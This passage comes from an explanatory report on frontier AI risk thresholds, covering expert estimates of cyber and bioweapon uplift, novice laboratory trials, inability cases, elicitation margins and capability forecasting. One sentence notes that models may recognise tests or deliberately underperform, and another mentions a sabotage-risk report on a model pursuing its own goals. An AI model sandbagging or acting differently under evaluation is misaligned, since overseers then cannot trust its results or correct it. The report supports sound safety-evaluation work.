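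The 90% range depends heavily on the assumption that the four quantities are independent. If attacks become easier, more criminals will probably attempt them, so high values will tend to occur together. If all four quantities rose and fell together, the range would run from $12 million to about $3.1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

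An average also doesn't show whether the harm would come from many smaller incidents or a rare catastrophe. An expected loss of $192 million a year could mean 19 ransom attacks of about $10 million each, or a 1% chance of a single $19 billion disaster. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries tend to set several limits, each pairing a severity with a likelihood. SaferAI asks experts for a range around the average, so its method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such disasters separately.

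### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

SaferAI first tried the benchmark method on one stage of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully after tricking its way into a large company. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

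The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought that one can learn little from tidy exercises about the messy work of building real malware. For a task that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the first group's final estimates were 55–60%, and both estimates from the second group were 33%. A trial that compared attackers with and without AI might settle this dispute, but higher test scores would not, because the groups disagreed about what the scores mean.

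Only seven experts answered all the pilot's questions, with fifteen minutes for each task, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The percentages therefore illustrate the method but are not reliable estimates of risk.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine complete scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. It used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the level without AI. A model that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. AI increased both the number of attacks and their chance of success,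 and no single quantity explained the higher losses in every scenario.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransom attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 people, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to make 50 sets of estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity specialists.

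In the ransom scenario, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

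In two scenarios, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could hinder an attacker, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average loss. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

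Simulated experts are least useful for capabilities that do not exist yet. The human experts reasonably became less certain when they assessed capabilities beyond those of existing models, but the simulated experts did not. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study, reports a similar contrast on a much broader question. The middle 90% of risk estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among AI models and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers. Agreement among language models is weak evidence that their estimates are right, since they learn from much of the same text.

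Both the human and the simulated estimates assume that attackers can get past a model's safeguards, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Because they describe the harm before anyone acts to prevent it, they are suited to setting a threshold but not to judging residual risk.

### Estimates of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports what the institute calls the largest study of expert views on how large language models (LLMs) might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The institute recruited some of the experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which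 may have favoured people who already took the danger seriously, but the generalists gave similar answers.

Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory experiments. Participants also considered a world in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with and without safeguards.

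| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users getting around a model's restrictions and a law requiring companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. In the scenario, developers also had to keep the weights of frontier models private, so the 0.4% figure does not apply if anyone can download such a model.

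Most experts expected the tested capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the virology test, they found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025. If the experts' conditional answers reflected what they believed, they should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

Respondents may have raised their risk estimates fivefold partly because a model that passes the test years early is also a sign that AI is improving faster than expected. The capability itself may therefore account for only part of the increase. To estimate the effect of one capability, an analyst has to ask respondents to assume that the rest of AI progress is unchanged.

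In the table, the median expert also assigned a slightly higher risk to good answers on a test than to half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus, although the second is much closer to an actual attack. The gap may be only noise, so differences of this size probably mean little.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar probabilities with a different method, using historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. In his scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar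 median estimates, though with high uncertainty.

Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's question set only a minimum of 100,000 deaths. At that minimum, the rise from 0.3% to 1.25% adds 950 expected deaths a year, less than a tenth of Righetti's figure, even though the probability rises by about the same amount in both estimates. A probability of disaster is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the disaster's severity.

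### Linking a laboratory trial to risk

A laboratory trial measures uplift more directly than a written test. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant.

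For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters about what such results mean for the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. The novices did worse than most respondents had expected, but learning this lowered the median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

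A developer could use these answers to set a threshold. If it will accept an annual risk of at most 0.5%, a straight line between the first two points gives a threshold of about a 15% success rate. The developer could then run the trial on each new model.

A fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubles the estimated risk. This is plausible because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to spread the virus. The survey also included accidental laboratory leaks, which helping novices would hardly affect.

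Anthropic's September finding about known weapons shows that the trial is already out of date as evidence about current models. But the link between success rates and risk can still be useful, because it does not depend on which model produced the success.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

The main objection to these estimates is that a figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement but is a summary of guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes much of the research on AI and biological risk as speculative or methodologically limited. That 2024 review concerned older models, but estimates in the later surveys still vary enormously. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their nine cyber scenarios.

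A range of estimates also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Analysts cannot give such harms a probability, as *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while another, working independently, estimates their likelihood and cost as an insurer would. This would lengthen the list of scenarios but could never complete it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

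Defenders of numerical estimates reply that avoiding numbers is worse. A developer that requires stronger safeguards at "significant" uplift has decided that less uplift is tolerable, which assumes a view of how likely and how bad the harm would be. Leaving that view unstated does not make it more accurate, and others cannot check it. Disagreements are also easier to see in numbers. Without them, the two groups in SaferAI's pilot might both have said that AI would help criminals "somewhat", and nobody would have noticed how much their estimates differed.

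This is a good reason to make estimates, but not to trust a single result. In the ransom example, suppose the regulator's limit were $1 billion a year instead of $100 million. If the quantities were independent, about 97% of the simulated losses would be below the limit, and the capability would look fairly safe. If the quantities rose and fell together, only about 84% would be. Both figures come from the same expert ranges, so a developer that published only the first would be presenting the false precision that critics fear.

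A developer should publish the inputs to its harm estimate, its reasons for choosing them, and the results under different assumptions. It should round the results to the precision the evidence supports. If different values within the plausible range would lead to different decisions, the estimate cannot settle the decision. The developer then needs either better evidence on the input that matters most or a threshold low enough to allow for the uncertainty.

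A useful estimate should also make a prediction that could turn out wrong. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will launch many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Biological estimates are much harder to check this way. If the annual risk of a major epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one would be 97%, and even at 1.5% it would be 86%. A decade without a major epidemic would hardly help to decide which figure was right, so researchers have to test the parts of the model, such as how often novices succeed in the laboratory.

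## How to test whether a model is still below a threshold, and with what margin

A developer that has defined a threshold and estimated the harm that crossing it could cause must then test whether its model is still below it. Developers usually start with quick automated tests and use slower methods only if the results are inconclusive. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, with a margin for what the tests missed and for what may change before the next round of testing.

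### From automated tests to a judgement

An automated test is a set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Its simplest use is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), this is usually enough for models that are well behind the frontier. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already released without special safeguards, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests for the ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill.

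In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike an automated test, they can follow up on a half-useful answer or notice that a fluent one is wrong. But they may also fill gaps in the answers that would have stopped a novice. A controlled uplift trial avoids this problem by giving the model to the kind of person the threshold describes.

These steps often overlap. A developer might run an uplift trial early, for instance, to check whether a supposed obstacle really stops people.

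The final step is a judgement. OpenAI calls its judgement "holistic", meaning that it considers how reliable each test is as well as the results. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision. In both cases, the company making the decision also wants to release the model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, would instead have an outside organisation review the evidence and share in the final decision.

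### How a test can rule out a capability

Most of the tests that take less work to run are rule-out tests. A model that fails one is below the threshold, but a model that passes may be on either side. METR sets two conditions for such a test. The task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous capability, so that a model unable to do it very likely lacks that capability. The model must also fail even after a serious effort to make it succeed.

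A model that could guide a novice through making a virus should be able to explain why a routine laboratory experiment went wrong. A model that can't do this is almost certainly below the threshold, but one that can may still be useless to a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

Failing a capability test can be stronger evidence that a model is below a threshold than passing is that it is above. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above the threshold. A model above it would fail the test 5% of the time, while a model below it would fail 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 37%.

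If testing is careless, a model's failure loses most of its value as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Suppose that, with poor prompting, a model above the threshold would fail half the time and a model below it would fail 80% of the time. A failure would then lower the probability that the model is above the threshold only from 20% to about 14%.

Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. Developers could once point out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, but in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk,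 so developers have fewer inexpensive tests to rely on when they most need them.

The same thing has happened with AI research. In 2025 Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research simply by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that ruling out the lower threshold with confidence had become increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

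### The structure of an inability case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability case argues that the model could not do the harm even if someone removed its safeguards. The four things that Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show before it kept its existing safeguards amount to such a case:

1. The company has mapped the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and its tests leave out no route that carries substantial risk.
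2. The tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and the low scores reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test.
3. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model.
4. The company has forecast how far more training and better techniques are likely to raise the results before the next full round of tests.

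The third part is elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools or further training. Anthropic assumed that attackers might get around a model's safety training or steal its weights, so it tested versions without that training. At a minimum, it fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

The case fails if any part is wrong. A developer that was 95% sure of each of the four parts would be only about 81% sure of the whole, if the errors were independent. The claim about threat models is probably the hardest to check, because it implies that nobody has overlooked anything important.

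METR's template extends the argument to future models. Before training a larger model, a developer has to argue that the next increase in scale will not cross any threshold for which it lacks safeguards. The developer also publishes two scores for each threshold. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that it has not crossed the threshold. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer cannot safely conclude whether it has crossed.

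### What an uplift trial can rule out

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, the largest of its kind. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

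The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The AI group was no better at completing all three core tasks. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered that chance by about a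 quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to measure uplift well. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the observed rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial still puts an upper limit on the success rate with AI. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, so the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 1% to 13%. A developer using the 15% threshold derived earlier from forecasters' answers could therefore conclude that mid-2025 models were below it, at least for people who used them as these novices did.

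Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

Tests done entirely at a computer give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not making full use of them. The study had only 57 participants, and its tasks involved no hands-on laboratory work.

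One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the large trial and found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group were counted as requesting the right pieces and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the laboratory step may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

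Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A trial result therefore goes out of date sooner if the obstacle was the quality of the model's advice than if it was the user's manual skill. Anyone who relies on an old trial needs to know which of these obstacles limited its participants.

Trials are also slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, during which four new frontier models came out. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests used for each release still support the conclusions developers draw from them. This would work for hosted models, whose safeguards a developer can tighten after a bad result, but not for an irreversible release.

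### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model can do at least as much as it does in a test. Someone may later improve its performance with a better prompt, new tools or further training, without paying to build a new model. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the gains from improving a model after its initial training. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures apply to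 particular techniques on particular benchmarks, and combining techniques does not simply multiply their gains.

Developers have had difficulty turning such estimates into a routine measurement. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had no metric for the combined effect of these improvements, so it used elapsed time as a proxy and tested again once six months' worth had accumulated. Tests can also omit known techniques. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not let the model write out its reasoning or take the best of several attempts, both basic ways to raise a score.

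Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, which would make a low score less reassuring.

### Working out the margin

A developer can allow for later improvements by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level, but it needs a common scale to measure that margin. One candidate is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that models from different years can be compared. A model with three times the effective compute of another performs as if it had been trained with the same algorithms and three times as much computation.

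Suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year, which is threefold between six-monthly tests, and that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning will later add the equivalent of another fivefold increase. A model just below the trigger today could have a successor before the next test that, with those improvements, is equivalent to a model with 3 × 5 = 15 times the effective compute. To keep the successor below the dangerous level, the developer has to set the trigger at one-fifteenth of the effective compute at that level.

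The margin changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Margin if later gains are fivefold | Margin if later gains are twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 9 | 35 |
| 6 months | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| 12 months | 9 | 45 | 180 |

More frequent testing helps, but it doesn't reduce the gains that come after a test. The margin also has to cover growth during testing. If a round lasts a month, effective compute grows by another factor of 1.2 before anyone has the results, which raises the margin from 15 to 18.

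The developer then has to turn the margin into a test score. If scores on some test rise by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a 15-fold margin equals about 24 points. A developer that thinks a score of 80% would be dangerous should therefore act when a model scores about 56%. This calculation only works if scores rise steadily. If the ability appears suddenly, a model could go from a harmless score to a dangerous one between two tests.

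Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to test at least every three months and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months. That would leave a factor of about 3.5 for later improvements, less than the fivefold assumed above.

In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months, because it had finished its latest round three days late and thought that rushed elicitation produced worse tests. With the longer interval, a sixfold buffer would have left only a factor of two for later improvements. But the company also stopped using a fixed buffer, conceding that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish one and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques.

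In its revised policy, Anthropic committed to a full assessment whenever a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of improvements in technique. It promised to leave "headroom" for later gains but gave no figure. A developer that waited for a fourfold increase and expected fivefold later gains would need a 20-fold margin in effective compute (4 × 5).

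Anthropic replaced this scheme too when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. A risk report can draw on far more evidence than a single multiple of compute, but outsiders could compare a sixfold buffer with the rate of progress and see that it looked thin. A developer that cannot calculate a precise margin can still publish a rough one, along with the growth rate and later gains it assumed.

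### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

A wide margin creates a long period in which a developer can show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Anthropic foresaw this in its policy and committed to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not make the case that a model was below it.

Anthropic first applied the stronger safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and explained the decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but expected later models to come close. So it decided in advance to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model, whether or not tests showed they were needed.

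Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and noted that determining this takes longer the closer a model is to the threshold. It added filters to block dangerous biological information and tightened the security of the model's weights, and said it might remove these measures if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic could rule out the next threshold up, so the model did not need even stronger protections.

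OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with a browser and other software. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". That August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

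The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision. Its *Risky Business* presents classifying a system without definitive evidence as an example for other developers to follow. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, says the new system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on the company's tests. If so, the scores alone do not explain why OpenAI activated the safeguards when it did. The system's access to tools might justify the change, or the company might have become more cautious about similar results. A developer should say which reason applies, because a rule that depends on what the developer "cannot rule out" gives it a lot of discretion over when to activate safeguards.

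In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did not want to rely only on a subjective verdict, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It had committed to do the same for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This middle course is useful when the safeguard is a piece of analysis, but it would not work for a safeguard such as a filter, which is either running or not.

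By September, Anthropic no longer had to rely on precaution when applying its threshold on known weapons, because it had found that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. In the same month OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, which TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as the company's first model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, one level above High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, lists evaluations for Critical capability in biology as well as cybersecurity, and for High capability in AI self-improvement. Developers thus have to rule out higher levels of capability, where failure is more dangerous and good tests are harder to build. METR expects trials of whether AI helps expert teams design novel weapons to be much harder than trials with novices, because experts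 are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

### What false alarms cost

Precaution has drawbacks even when the safeguards work as intended. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic calls such errors inevitable, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Running the filters also takes a moderate amount of extra computing power, according to the company. A false alarm can last more than a year. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes about 15 months to grow 15-fold, so a developer that acts at the trigger could restrict its models for that long before a new model reaches the dangerous level without relying on later improvements.

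Using safeguards before they are needed has some benefit, because the company learns how they fail and can reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests before the danger is real. METR distinguishes when a developer should start building safeguards from when they have to work reliably, and suggests that early use helps make them reliable in time. This is a good argument for switching safeguards on early, but a weaker one for keeping them as strict as they would need to be for a model known to be dangerous.

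A rough calculation suggests that even a small chance that a model is above the threshold can justify safeguards. Righetti estimates that AI that helps novices make viruses would add about $100 billion a year in harm. Safeguards that prevented 90% of that harm, roughly the share in the forecasters' survey, and cost $500 million a year in computing, delay and lost uses would be worth their cost if the chance were more than 0.6%. If the harm were a hundred times smaller, the chance would have to exceed 56%. The calculation assumes that attackers could not switch to another model with weaker protection.

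For biological weapons, the case for precaution is strong unless the harm estimates are far too high. It is weaker for thresholds where the likely damage is smaller or where safeguards would block much useful work. For instance, network defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so a strict filter could leave some systems less secure.

Treating a threshold as crossed when it can't be ruled out is easiest if the safeguards already exist. Anthropic could release Opus 4 while unsure whether it had crossed a threshold because it had spent months preparing protections that it could turn on at launch. If a threshold calls for security that nobody can yet provide, treating it as crossed means holding the model back, perhaps for years. That gives the developer a strong reason to find its own tests reassuring. An outside reviewer is most useful here, and should be free to run new tests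 as well as read the developer's account of the old ones.

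## How to forecast when a threshold will be crossed

A developer that needs eighteen months to build a safeguard has to judge whether a model will require it sooner. The European Union's Code of Practice also calls for such estimates from developers. Most forecasters pick a quantity that has changed steadily, such as training computation or the length of task a model can finish. They extrapolate the trend, then argue about what value would be dangerous. The steadiest quantities tend to be the least closely connected to harm, so forecasters often have to choose between precision and relevance.

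### From computation to training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation. The relationship is called a scaling law, and a common form is:

L(C) = h + c / C^γ

Here L is the loss and C is the training computation. The developer trains several smaller models to estimate the constants h, c and γ, then uses the formula to predict the loss of a larger one. The constant h is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. If γ were 0.05, ten times as much computation would cut the rest of the loss by 11%, and a thousand times as much would cut it by 29%.

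Another version of the law separates the number of weights, N, from the amount of training text, D, because a developer can use the same amount of computation to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, about one-seventeenth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

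Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is useful for planning a training run but does not show whether the model can plan a cyberattack. Their constants also apply only to one way of building models, so a developer that changes its training data or methods has to estimate them again.

### From benchmarks to task scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed a method that predicts task scores without training new models. They collected the results of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so they could compress the eight scores into a few underlying abilities. One ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores between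 models, and three explained about 97%.

With a single ability S, the method comes down to two equations:

S = ν + θ × log C

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βS))

The first equation gives a model's ability from its training computation. The constants ν and θ differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same computation. The second equation converts ability into a score on the task of interest. The score follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to a perfect score.

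The shape of the curve matters a great deal for a model that still scores near zero. Suppose a model scores 2% and each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to the term α + βS. The next three scores are 13%, 53% and 89%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through 2% and 13% would expect the next score to be 24% instead of 53%.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet. By September they had checked these against 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and found them accurate. In a separate test, they used results from only much weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require many actions.

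These are good results, but a forecaster needs some models that score at least slightly above chance on the task. If every model scores zero, many curves fit the data equally well. The curve's steepness is also hard to estimate from low scores. In the example above, if each tenfold increase added 1.5 instead of 2, the score after a hundredfold increase would be 29%, not 53%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

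A forecaster can also extend a trend in ability over time without considering computation. Epoch AI estimates how hard each of many benchmarks is, then combines them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, which charts the data. Epoch gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a 150, so a model's score is informative only when compared with another's.

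In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The record was 174 as of Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, was at about 168 when that model came out, so the record came about five months ahead of the trend.

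Part of that gap may come from changes to the index, because Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but by November Epoch put the score at 169.

Suppose analysts expect a dangerous capability at a score of 180. The trend line reaches 180 in September 2027. A forecaster who starts from Fable 5.2's score and adds 14 points a year gets April 2027. September is the better forecast if Fable 5.2 is an unusually strong release, but if progress has sped up again, a model may reach 180 even before April.

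Epoch also publishes a range around the line. It recalculates the index 500 times with resampled data and fits a line each time. The probability that the next leading model, released at time t, will score at most x is the average over the 500 versions of:

F((x − a − bt) / s)

In this formula, a and b are the line's starting level and slope, s is the typical scatter of models around it, and F is Student's t distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. For 1 January 2027, the central forecast is 170 and the 90% range is 166 to 176. That range covers more than eight months of progress at the current rate.

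The calculation assumes the line stays straight. Epoch's line for models without reasoning, extended to November 2026, gives a score of about 146, which is 28 points below the actual record. The 90% range around that line was only about five points either way, because it reflected the scatter of past models and not the chance of a new training method.

A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. And a high score does not guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

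### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than an index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve equivalent to this one:

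P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

Here T is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures imply that k is about 0.8 and that the model would succeed about 91% of the time on one-hour tasks.

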